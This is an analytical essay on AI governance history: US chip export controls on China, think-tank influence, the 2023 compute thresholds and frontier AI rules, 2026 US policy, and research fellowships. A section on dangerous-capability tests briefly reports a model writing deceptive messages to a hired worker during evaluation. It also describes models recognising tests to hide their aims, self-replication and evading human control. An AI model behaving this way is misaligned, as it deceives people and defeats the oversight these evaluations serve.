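On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted sales to China of high-performance chips and the equipment for making them. Sellers would need a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. The rules also covered chips made outside the United States using American technology, and they stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling China their best AI chips. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, called the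 rules a landmark in relations between the two countries.

The government did roughly what CSET had recommended on equipment, though it acted before the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join in January 2023. It did nearly the opposite on chips. Khan and Flynn would have let ordinary Chinese companies buy advanced chips, but the new rules were meant to keep the best ones from them.

The difference came from officials' belief that AI's abilities would rise steeply with computing power, so a small early restriction would have a large effect later, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), a history of President Biden's China policy based partly on interviews. Officials also dropped the old aim of keeping China a couple of generations behind. A buyer who can get only chips that are half as fast can buy twice as many, so a fixed lead in quality gives little protection against a buyer willing to pay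 for more chips. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

CSET's plan was to use chips to influence how China used AI. By October 2022, the aim was to limit how much AI China could build. That aim is uncomfortably close to the pursuit of superiority that CSET's funder had warned about.

The rules have changed often since then. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) covers the changes up to September 2025, and Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes the January 2026 loosening.

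| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | BIS bans the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China, and covers Chinese companies' sites abroad | Tighter |
| December 2024 | BIS adds advanced memory chips and more foreign-made equipment | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The "AI diffusion" rule sets limits on AI chip sales worldwide | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration abandons the diffusion rule | Looser |
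| August 2025 | It reverses its own ban on Nvidia's H20 chip and a similar AMD chip, in return for a 15% cut | Looser |
| January 2026 | BIS considers licences for chips like Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming refusal | Looser |
| November 2026 | Data centres abroad need licences for chips that give Chinese companies significant computing power | Tighter |

The last change followed a year and a half of confusion about Chinese companies outside China. Quartz (2026) reported that after the administration dropped the diffusion rule, some of these companies may have bought Nvidia's newest chips without the required licences, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In guidance on 31 May, BIS (2026) told exporters that they still needed a licence to supply chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was, but it left open whether such companies could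 rent them.

The November rule addresses the rental loophole, which Khan had described nearly six years earlier. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the government fears that sellers will divert them to China, though many American-owned buyers are exempt.

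According to the announcement from BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The Treasury had been the most vocal opponent of strict controls in 2021 and 2022.

### Did the research cause the rules?

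80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* opens with CSET as its example of research that proved useful. In this account, CSET began studying a niche subject in 2019 and was ready when the government needed expertise. Its researchers testified to Congress about hardware controls, and Matheny became an adviser to the president. 80,000 Hours does not say that CSET caused the 2022 rules, and it warns that people can rarely tell whether research affected a policy, or whether the policy was good. Founders Pledge's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* goes further and finds evidence that CSET has "positively influenced" US policy. Founders Pledge advises donors and names Open Philanthropy as its research partner.

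The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, and its account begins before CSET had published anything on chips. In 2019 the first Trump administration tried to cut off the Chinese company Huawei from American technology, but had little success because suppliers could ship goods from outside the United States. In 2020 the administration closed that gap by claiming authority over foreign goods made with American tools. It also blacklisted China's leading chipmaker and pressed the Dutch government to hold back ASML's best machines. Khan and Flynn praised the Dutch in their paper for having already refused one export licence for such machines. Governments had therefore found at least part of the chokepoint and begun to use it before the paper was published.

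CSET still contributed a good deal. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that the two most influential groups outside government on this policy were CSET and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress. Matheny belonged to both. By 2021 Khan, Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra had all moved from CSET to the White House. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the controls.

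The research also mattered in an argument inside the government. Treasury officials thought that China would catch up anyway, and that the United States would have more influence over China if it still relied on American chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the work of CSET and the commission provided the counterargument that China lacked the expertise to build chipmaking machines. CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* had examined that weakness in detail.

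But the right people and a good argument did not get the policy adopted quickly. Officials had a plan by late 2021, and disputes between departments and industry lobbying then delayed it for most of a year. In August 2022 House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile launches and naval exercises around the island. One official told the Carnegie Endowment that this "enabled us to pull the trigger". Flynn had expected clear research to open the floodgates, but here the research was finished and the timing still depended on a military crisis.

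Both histories rely on the memories of people who took part, some of whom had worked at CSET or with its former staff and have reason to remember its ideas as important. But the accounts agree on the main events and include the opponents' views. Based on them, CSET very likely affected the design of the controls and how quickly the new administration took them up. They are much weaker evidence that there would have been no controls without CSET, since the previous administration was already moving toward them.

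The government's policy also differed from what CSET had published. In 2021 Khan wanted most chip sales to continue. In 2025, after helping to design the controls, he told The Wire China that selling China unlimited numbers of a weakened version of Nvidia's next chip would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy". This fits Dafoe's field-building model, in which the expertise matters more than the papers. The results of the chip ban, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about the quality of the 2020 and 2021 recommendations.

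### Did the controls slow China down?

The best evidence that the controls have an effect is how hard Chinese companies work to get around them. These companies would have little reason to rent American chips in Malaysia if they could buy equally good ones at home. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it wanted.

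The size of the effect is harder to judge. Khan and Flynn put China's best factories about half a decade behind in April 2020. In December 2024, the best Chinese chips were still about five years behind the top of the market, according to Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024). The two estimates measure slightly different things, but if both are roughly right, the gap stayed about the same. That could mean that the controls cancelled out the effect of China's enormous subsidies, or that they made little difference to a gap that would have persisted anyway.

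Critics say that the controls achieved this delay by using up the leverage that made them possible. CNAS (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, called the policy a bet that harming China's abilities now was worth more than keeping influence over it for later. It described the bet as safe in the short term but predicted that the chokepoints would weaken. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* found signs of both the delay and the loss of leverage. China had lost access to equipment it needed for the next generation of chips, but it was investing more in its own industry and buying less from American companies, which need the revenue to pay for research.

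Nvidia's results are a partial check on that last fear, which Khan had shared. China provided 21% of Nvidia's revenue in 2022 and 13% in 2024, but Nvidia's sales there almost tripled, which implies that its total revenue grew nearly fivefold. A worldwide boom in AI more than replaced whatever Nvidia lost in China, so the severe damage that Khan had feared from a broad ban did not happen, at least to the company with the most to lose. Smaller firms and equipment makers may have done worse.

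The dispute about self-reliance is less settled. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, argued in 2025 that the Biden rules had wrongly assumed China could not make enough chips to export. Other supporters of sales point out that engineers who learn Nvidia's software tend to stay with its chips, so selling to China keeps its developers dependent. CNAS (2025) granted that this argument had some merit but disputed that it justified the sales. The argument is complicated by the Chinese government's efforts to replace foreign chips, which began before 2022. Khan and Flynn wrote in 2020 that the government wanted independence by around 2030. The controls gave Chinese companies a stronger commercial reason to cooperate with this existing plan, and it is hard to separate the investment that the controls caused from the investment that would have happened anyway.

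### Is slowing China good?

Evidence that the controls slowed China does not settle whether they made the arrival of advanced AI safer, because a policy can achieve its purpose and still do harm. Bostrom's point that a longer lead leaves time for safety work supports the controls, since keeping Chinese laboratories further behind gives American ones more room to be careful. However, the extra time reduces the danger only if somebody uses it for safety work, and American companies also race one another, with gaps between them that the controls do not widen.

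But the controls have also strained relations between the two countries. China has responded by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths. The Carnegie Endowment blames the controls, along with disputes over Ukraine and Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, for a deepening crisis in late 2022. The two presidents met that November partly to stop relations from getting worse, so the damage was not beyond repair. But avoiding arms races was one of the few recommendations Flynn considered robust in 2017, and it is hard to reconcile with a policy of keeping the largest possible lead over a rival.

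The original justification has also weakened. Biden's officials defended the controls as a way to hold back China's military. In May 2025 the Trump administration restricted exports of chip-design software in response to China's limits on rare earths, then lifted the restriction in July after China agreed to resume some sales. Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI plan, called the military explanation "a nice lie" and thought the real purpose was economic competition. Khan had advised governments against using the controls for purely economic aims. CSET had hoped that the prospect of getting the controls removed would encourage better behaviour by China's military and surveillance agencies. If China concludes that the controls are a bargaining tool, it has less reason to expect that better behaviour would get them removed.

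The balance of the arguments depends a good deal on when the most important advances in AI arrive. If they come while China still needs foreign machines, the controls will delay China when it matters most. If they come after China has built its own industry, the United States will have given up its influence for a lead that has since disappeared. Supply-chain research cannot determine which will happen.

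### What kind of question was it?

Luke Muehlhauser (2021), in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, listed CSET's work on semiconductors among the research since 2015 that he had found especially informative. He ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance and had investigated CSET's founding grant, so he was partly judging his own grantmaking. But he wrote before the 2022 rules, and he was praising what the papers taught him rather than any policy that came out of them.

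Most of what they taught him did not need disentangling. An industry analyst could work out who makes lithography machines, what share of the market they have and how long a competitor would take to catch up. Finding the answers took a lot of work, but the concepts and the law of export controls already existed. This supports Flynn's reviewers against the claim that a lack of well-posed questions was the main obstacle in 2017.

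Someone did have to decide that chips were worth studying, and that decision rested on the broad idea that computing power drives AI progress and is easier to control than algorithms or data. The idea probably came partly from the strategic thinking of the previous few years, but it was much simpler than the tangle Flynn had described, and CSET could act on it without first settling how AI would develop or what the best outcome would be.

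The decision to ban chip sales, by contrast, depended on how steeply AI improves with computing power, how soon the most important systems will arrive, and whether a larger American lead makes the world safer. By 2022 there was evidence on the first question, mostly from experiments at AI companies, but the other two were as unsettled as they had been in 2017. Flynn's warning about acting before anyone knows whether a policy will help or harm therefore still applies to the ban, and four years of results have not shown that he was wrong to give it.

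His other reason for waiting was that early policies are hard to undo. American chip rules have been quite easy to reverse, perhaps too easy for companies that have to plan around them. The diffusion rule lasted about four months, and the ban on the H20 was even shorter. China's response is more durable, since a new American licensing policy does not close the factories that Chinese companies have built or make them trust American suppliers again. The narrower plan of 2020 would have kept more options open, because a government can cut off chip sales at any time, but the customers it cuts off may no longer need to buy when sales resume.

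## The frontier AI rules written from 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the United States announced its chip controls, and governments suddenly wanted proposals for AI in general. European officials, who were already negotiating a law on AI, were "scrambling to keep up", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). In May 2023 the White House asked for suggestions on its AI priorities, and CNAS's *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”* (2023) proposed measures for the most capable general-purpose models. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. EU negotiators reached a deal on their AI Act on 8 December.

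Flynn had warned in 2017 that the time for action might come suddenly, and had hoped that the field would know what it wanted by then. The field still did not know in 2023, but some of the people who had helped him with his post no longer thought it should wait until it did. In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Frontier AI Regulation* that uncertainty about the best approach "should not impede immediate action". Their co-authors included Leung, Brundage and O'Keefe, who all worked at OpenAI by then. They listed several unknowns, including how dangerous future models would become, how soon, and whether building them would still take enormous resources. They also disagreed with one another about how to define the models they wanted to regulate.

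Three ideas circulating that summer later entered law: a threshold of computing power to decide which models the rules cover, tests for dangerous capabilities, and safety duties on developers.

### A threshold of computing power

A rule for the most capable models has to identify them, preferably before anyone trains them. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They admitted that this was too vague for a law, since someone would have to judge a model's dangers before knowing whether the rules applied. In an appendix, they considered alternatives and found none "fully satisfying". The simplest was to cover any general model trained with more than a set number of calculations, "for example, 10^26". Developers plan that number in advance. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that this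 much computing would cost about $100 million, and a company that can spend that much can probably afford to comply.

The number of calculations depends on the size of the model and the amount of training data. For each token (a word or part of a word), a model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens, the total is

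*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26, operations. A model half that size reaches the same total with 34 trillion tokens.

Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, had proposed a similar threshold to senators in April 2023. By then he was head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does a lot of work for the US government. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) suggested using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models. His colleague Jeff Alstott testified in September and, in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023), put the threshold for security and safety requirements at 10^26 operations, which he called "several times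 larger than any AI system made before".

Biden's executive order (Federal Register, 2023) used the Defense Production Act to require reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. These thresholds applied until the Commerce Department set its own conditions.

| 2023 | Line for a training run | Line for a cluster |
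|---|---|---|
| Matheny, April | 10^27 bit operations, or about 6 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers | 1,000 AI chips |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July | 10^26 operations, as an example | None |
| Alstott, September | 10^26 operations | 10,000 advanced chips |
| US order, October | 10^26 operations | 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips at the time |
| EU deal, December | 10^25 operations | None |

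The American threshold for training runs hardly changed during these six months, while the threshold for clusters rose about tenfold at each step. Neither witness derived his figures from anything. The order's two thresholds are at least consistent with each other. A cluster at the reporting threshold would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical peak, and about a month at a more realistic 40% of peak.

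The EU set its threshold ten times lower than the American one. According to Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, the deal classified the top tier of models automatically by computing power and let the European Commission adjust the criteria as technology changed. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker thought even this threshold was too lenient, arguing that models trained with 10^24 operations already carried risks that should not be left to self-regulation (Hacker, 2023). Serious proposals made within six weeks of each other thus differed by a factor of a hundred. The choice matters because the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above the European threshold and below the American one.

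Officials and their advisers improvised the numbers, but the idea behind them was older. CSET's work on chips had treated computing power as the input to AI that governments could most easily control. Then in 2020, researchers at OpenAI measured how predictably language models improved with more computing power. Ben Buchanan, who moved from CSET to the White House and later became its special adviser on AI, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that this work "put real math behind the intuition" a few people already had. The finding gave officials reason to believe that a threshold would pick out roughly the right models.

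The fullest strategic argument came out too late for either text. In February 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explained that computing power suits regulation because outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, anyone can count it, and few companies make the chips. Sastry and Heim had both commented on the July 2023 paper, so their ideas were probably circulating before then. In May, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) examined where to set thresholds, when to update them and what might replace them, and treated them as a first filter. Flynn had expected policy to follow once researchers had produced well-posed questions, but in this case researchers got a well-posed question from a number that officials had already picked.

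California's record suggests that lawmakers don't necessarily use researchers' answers. Its first bill on frontier models, SB 1047, combined the 10^26-operation threshold with a training cost of over $100 million. Both figures appear together in the July 2023 paper. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Anderljung and colleagues had warned that a fixed threshold would let increasingly capable models escape regulation as training methods improved, and had suggested lowering it by formula. If methods become three times as efficient each year, after two years a developer needs only about 1.1 × 10^25 operations to match what 10^26 achieved before. LawAI, a legal research institute, repeated the warning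 in comments to California's expert group on frontier models.

SB 53 did fix another weakness the paper had identified. Somebody could take an openly released model just below the compute threshold and train it past that threshold, so the law counts the compute used in later fine-tuning towards a model's total.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

The computing power used to train a model shows how much effort went into it, but not what it can do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) proposed that developers test whether a model is able to cause extreme harm and whether it is inclined to. Extreme harm meant, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The paper listed nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, deception, acquiring weapons, and spreading copies of itself. It recommended that developers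 treat a model as highly dangerous if it could cause such harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that its goals were bad.

This idea draws more on earlier strategy research than the other two do. Dafoe, Garfinkel, Leung and Christiano were co-authors of the paper, which cites Carlsmith on how people might lose power to AI. One of the nine capabilities is situational awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, which Christiano's influence-seeking systems would need in order to hide their aims. The paper also did some useful disentangling by separating what a model can do from what it is inclined to do. Developers can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack while people still disagree about whether AI will ever be inclined to carry one out.

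The rest of the case came from experience with new models. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it much more capable, so a developer could easily release a model without knowing what it could do. The Alignment Research Center had also shown that testing was feasible. Before the wider release of GPT-4 and Claude, it tested whether they could spread on their own, and during this work it used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker hired online.

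But nobody had a complete set of tests. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that a model might behave well because it recognised the test, that developers might train models to pass, and that good results could create a false sense of security. There were also too few outside auditors. Shevlane and colleagues still asked governments to require audits of highly capable general models.

The list of dangers reached the White House quickly. The left column below is from *Frontier AI Regulation*, and the right column is from the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", its term for a potentially dangerous general model.

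| July paper | October order |
|---|---|
| Lets a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons | Makes it much easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Provides unprecedented abilities for cyberattack | Enables powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting flaws automatically |
| Evades human control "through means of deception and obfuscation" | Evades human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation" |
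| Produces highly persuasive, personalised disinformation | Not in the definition |

The similar wording in the third row is probably not a coincidence. Either the drafters used the paper, or the same people contributed to both. The order's questions for companies also covered "self-replication or propagation", which resembles an item on the May list.

Officials adopted the description of the dangers without having tests to detect them. The order told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to produce testing guidelines within 270 days. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any relevant tests they had run. This was a sensible way to act under uncertainty, but companies that had done little testing would have had few results to report.

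### Duties on developers

Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to assess a model's risks before release, let outside experts examine it, use the results to decide whether to release it, and monitor it afterwards. They suggested repeating a lighter assessment about every three months, because users find new ways to get more out of a model. A chatbot that could answer only school-level biology questions would need no special treatment. A company with a system that could design a pandemic virus and order its manufacture should not release it and should consider deleting it. They thought voluntary promises would not be enough, and that governments might need to license the release of such models, or even their development.

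Much less of this came from research on the long-term future of AI. The duties resemble established practice in other industries, such as internal audit and incident reporting, and a recent survey of experts had found wide support for several of them. Companies were also writing their own rules. Seven of them promised the White House in July 2023 to test models before release, and in September Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Other companies soon wrote similar policies.

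Governments then turned parts of this practice into rules. In July 2024, *From Principles to Rules* cited *Frontier AI Regulation* alongside British guidance, the EU Act and the US order in discussing what regulators might require.

| | US order | EU Act and code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Report the results of safety tests | Evaluate the model and assess large-scale risks | Publish how the company assesses catastrophic risks |
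| Other duties | Report training plans and the security of model weights | Reduce those risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| Can the government stop a release? | No | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | No |
| Status | Revoked in January 2025 | Duties apply since August 2025 | In effect since January 2026 |

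The American order and SB 53 left out the strongest proposal, licensing. A president has little authority to create a licensing system without Congress, and California's governor had already vetoed a stronger bill. SB 53 relies mainly on public disclosure. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary company commitments into accountability the state can enforce. The law's heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue over $500 million, according to BillTrack50. In the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), lawmakers acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that another law might then be needed.

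The last negotiating session on the EU's AI Act took 37 hours, according to *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (Breton, 2023). Foundation models were among the main points of disagreement. The Act requires developers of top-tier models to assess and reduce large-scale risks but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code over several months, and it was published in July 2025. It lists four risks for companies to consider in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

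Drafting the code gave researchers time to do what Flynn had wanted, though only after the law had passed. Markus Anderljung and Yoshua Bengio helped to lead the work. Bengio had co-written both *Model evaluation for extreme risks* and the 2024 paper on computing power. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act.

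### Who drafted the American order?

RAND's role in the order became a political issue. In a letter to Matheny, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in the safety section. RAND's spokesperson described its role as making initial recommendations for some provisions. The senator also noted that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million the previous year, and claimed that the order contained all six of Alstott's recommendations.

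The letter is openly hostile, and that last claim is an exaggeration. Alstott had wanted an independent assessment of frontier models, with the power to hold back unsafe ones, but the order required only reports. Still, RAND very likely shaped the section, because his and Matheny's public testimony together contains the legal authority, the threshold for training runs and the reporting of clusters. Both men had worked in the White House and knew which existing powers a president could use. Neither of the 2023 papers explains those powers in such practical terms.

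Buchanan's recollections are the closest thing to an insider's account, although they deal mostly with the chip controls. He remembers a colleague telling him in a meeting that he had worked out the theory, but that the government's work was practice. He came to agree that in many cases "the theory isn't that difficult". He and others had written about computing power in 2019 and 2020, but getting departments to act took far longer. On his account, the scarce thing by 2021 was the ability to move a proposal through government. That is hard to reconcile with Flynn's claim that the main obstacle was a lack of well-posed questions.

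Critics of Open Philanthropy's influence saw these connections as a problem. Buchanan told the *Washington Examiner* that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*). A small group with shared funders can advise a government quickly, but its members' agreement is weak evidence that their advice is right, as was also true of Flynn's circle in 2017.

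### The complaint that researchers ignored bills

In 2025 a critic who ran an advocacy group in Washington argued that the field had far too many researchers. The critic counted about 202 full-time AI governance researchers in the United States and 56 advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to one, and thought that most of the researchers' papers did not discuss any particular law. The critic reasoned that only governments can change AI companies' incentives by law. Advocates are one step away from that, people who draft bills are two, and people who comment on proposals are three. Papers that classify risks or predict trends are further away. The critic therefore considered an argument about where to set a computing threshold worthless unless somebody has drafted a rule and somebody else is persuading politicians to adopt it.

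The argument is partly about numbers, since a surveyor can make a thousand builders more productive but isn't needed for two. The critic had also met congressional staff who didn't know basic facts about AI, such as that no law specifically protected whistleblowers at AI companies. Telling them these facts required no new research.

The count is rough and sorts people mostly by job title, and the critic did not publish the list behind it. The critic's group had also struggled to get money from the field's main funders, which gave the group a reason to think those funders were backing the wrong work. Still, only a large error in the ratio would change the conclusion that researchers greatly outnumbered advocates.

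Defenders of the research can reply that nobody could have written Biden's order so quickly without existing concepts and people to draw on. The order, issued at the end of October, contains a threshold that researchers had discussed in a July paper and a phrase from the same paper. In July, that discussion had looked three steps removed from policy. This fits Dafoe's field-building model of research.

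However, the reply justifies only a small part of the research. The useful papers contained little theory, but they had lists, definitions and example numbers that a drafter could copy. They also depended on people like Matheny and Alstott, who turned them into requests that a government could carry out. Under the critic's scheme, this work counts as drafting and advocacy.

SB 53 is evidence for both sides. An analysis for the California Legislature names three advocacy groups as the bill's sources: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Lawmakers also relied on a report on frontier AI by experts whom Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. Unlike most of the research in the critic's count, the report addressed a definite question, and lawmakers could use the answer in a bill.

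### What moved Washington in 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. According to press coverage reprinted by Encode, his administration returned to the subject in spring 2026 because Anthropic's Mythos and similar models had become so good at hacking that officials were meeting technology companies about the danger. The coverage also reported that the White House was considering mandatory government tests before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the approval of new medicines.

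Companies and some White House officials resisted the plan. By late May it had shrunk to an order with no mandatory powers, and even that fell through. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony, then called it off after a few last-minute phone calls. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the reversal to wealthy figures in the industry.

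Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. It asks companies to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as critical infrastructure operators. Agencies would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", a term the order left undefined, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* described the order as an admission that the administration had to "take some action, no matter how timid".

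The voluntary approach lasted ten days, until the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. The order had stopped short of licensing, but the government was now deciding whether a company could offer its models. Anderljung and colleagues had wanted any licensing system to come with published standards and checks on the government's power. Instead, the United States made a decision about one company under a law meant for foreign trade. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration's contradictory impulses on regulation undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI.

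Research had little to do with the timing or the strength of these measures. Mythos put the subject back on the agenda, and telephone calls led to the removal of most of what officials had planned. Some of the content was already in the 2023 papers, including the word "frontier" and the idea of testing models for dangerous abilities before release, and hacking was the first danger on the May list. But the June order selects models by what they can do, which Anderljung and colleagues had found the hardest approach to write into law, instead of by computing power.

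The same ideas appear in a draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. It would require outside audits, public reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, according to the consultancy EY. It would also override state laws on AI model development, probably including much of SB 53.

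## The career advice and its results

Governments that wrote rules for frontier AI from 2023 needed people who already knew the subject. Flynn had expected a sudden need of this kind, and he wrote *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* mainly to tell readers how to prepare for it. His advice depended on what a reader could offer:

- Anyone with a record of success at disentanglement should get in touch at once, even if they were reluctant to interrupt other work. FHI was hiring, and its deadline was two days away.
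- Experts in the fields he listed, such as Chinese politics or international law, should get in touch too, and should lean towards doing so if unsure.
- Experienced managers and administrators should apply for operations posts. Recent graduates could take junior ones for a few years.
- Everyone else should build career capital, seek influential posts and be ready to mobilise once the direction was clear. A powerful post in government was worth pursuing even at long odds.

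Flynn expected that a large majority of interested people could not contribute directly in the near term. 80,000 Hours later gave rough numbers for this in its career review. It wrote that, until recently, researchers had found it very hard to enter the field unless they could quickly become one of the top 30 or so people in it, whereas policy jobs could take hundreds of people.

### Finding people with a rare skill

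Flynn thought past success was the only good sign of talent for disentanglement. If he was right, recruiters can hire people with a record of success, but newcomers need time, and usually a salary, to produce their first. The field then depends on people who can get started without being hired, and recruiters don't learn whether anyone else has the talent.

The commenter who proposed an essay test was trying to solve this problem. Even a mediocre test could help. Suppose, for illustration, that 3 of 300 applicants have the aptitude, and that a short essay passes 90% of them but also 10% of the others. About 32 people pass, including two or three gifted ones, which raises the gifted share from 1% to 8%. If a second test is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, five or six people remain, and nearly half of them are gifted. The second test would have to be quite different from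 the first, such as several months of supervised work. Both tests require judges who can tell good work from bad, which Flynn thought was easy once the work was finished.

FHI soon used something similar. It set work tests for applicants to its Research Scholars Programme and asked summer fellowship applicants to write a research proposal solely for assessment. Nobody seems to have published how well these results predicted later research, so Flynn's claim that recruiters cannot spot the talent in advance remains untested.

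### Training people instead

The scholars programme came closest to testing whether people could learn the skill. The Future of Humanity Institute announced it as a two-year programme with about six salaried places, starting in October 2018. Its subject was what the institute's *Research Scholars Programme* calls macrostrategy, the study of which actions are particularly valuable for the long-term future. *What FHI’s Research Scholars Programme is like*, by the programme's project manager, covers the first two intakes and includes responses from about 11 of the 19 scholars. *Review of FHI’s Summer Research Fellowship 2020* covers a six-week remote programme, and GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) covers three-month fellowships with a supervised project.

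| Programme | Applications | Places taken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI scholars, first intake | About 150 | 9 | 6% |
| FHI scholars, second intake | About 250 | 10 | 4% |
| FHI summer fellowship, 2020 | About 300 | 27 | 9% |
| GovAI fellowships, 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 0.4% |
| GovAI fellowships, 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 0.5% |

GovAI said its 81 fellows in 2025 were a 125% increase, which implies 36 in 2024. The director's note in the same report gives the 2025 number as 74.

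Many of the FHI scholars loved the freedom, but several also struggled with it. One had written a master's thesis in mathematics, where a supervisor supplied the theorem and a proof was either valid or not. At FHI this scholar could use any method from any discipline, but often couldn't tell whether a paper was good or whether the work was going at a reasonable pace. Even if finished disentanglement is easy to recognise, as Flynn thought, that doesn't help a beginner who is halfway through. FHI offered six-week project cycles, quarterly reviews and advisory boards, but one scholar still wanted more senior people who could advise on a particular subject.

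Ten scholars were due to leave in autumn 2020, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) document *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of eight. Three were staying at FHI, one of them to manage the scholars programme. Two were starting further degrees, one was joining a new institute for AI ethics at Oxford, and one had a $200,000 grant to run a research organisation. Only Ashwin Acharya was going to a policy think tank, as an analyst at CSET. These were only first steps after the programme, and some of the scholars had worked on biosecurity or other subjects, so the plans are weak evidence of whether the programme produced people who could disentangle AI strategy. In May 2020, before the first group had finished, Open Philanthropy had recommended about $1.6 million to hire future scholars.

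The summer fellowship provides some evidence about how scarce talent was. Thirteen of its 27 fellows worked on AI governance. The organisers found more promising applicants than they had expected, and more researchers willing to be mentors. Eighteen people mentored 24 fellows, and at least ten others would probably have agreed if a fellow had been working on the right topic. This suggests that a shortage of places and organisers limited the field's growth as much as a shortage of talent did. However, the organisers were looking for promising young people, many of whom may have lacked the aptitude Flynn had in mind. The organisers expected most of the benefit to come from changed career plans, new contacts and new skills, and less from the research itself.

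GovAI reports that about 60% of its former fellows hold longer-term jobs in AI governance a year later. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked at 647 people from nine fellowships, including 118 from GovAI, and estimated that around 80% were still working in AI safety. He had no formal definition of such work, made the estimate quickly, and could include only people who listed the fellowship on LinkedIn. Those who left the field may be less likely to list it, which would make the figure too high. He also estimated that about 30 of the alumni worked at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams. Anyone who shares Flynn's fear of doing harm might consider some of those careers harmful.

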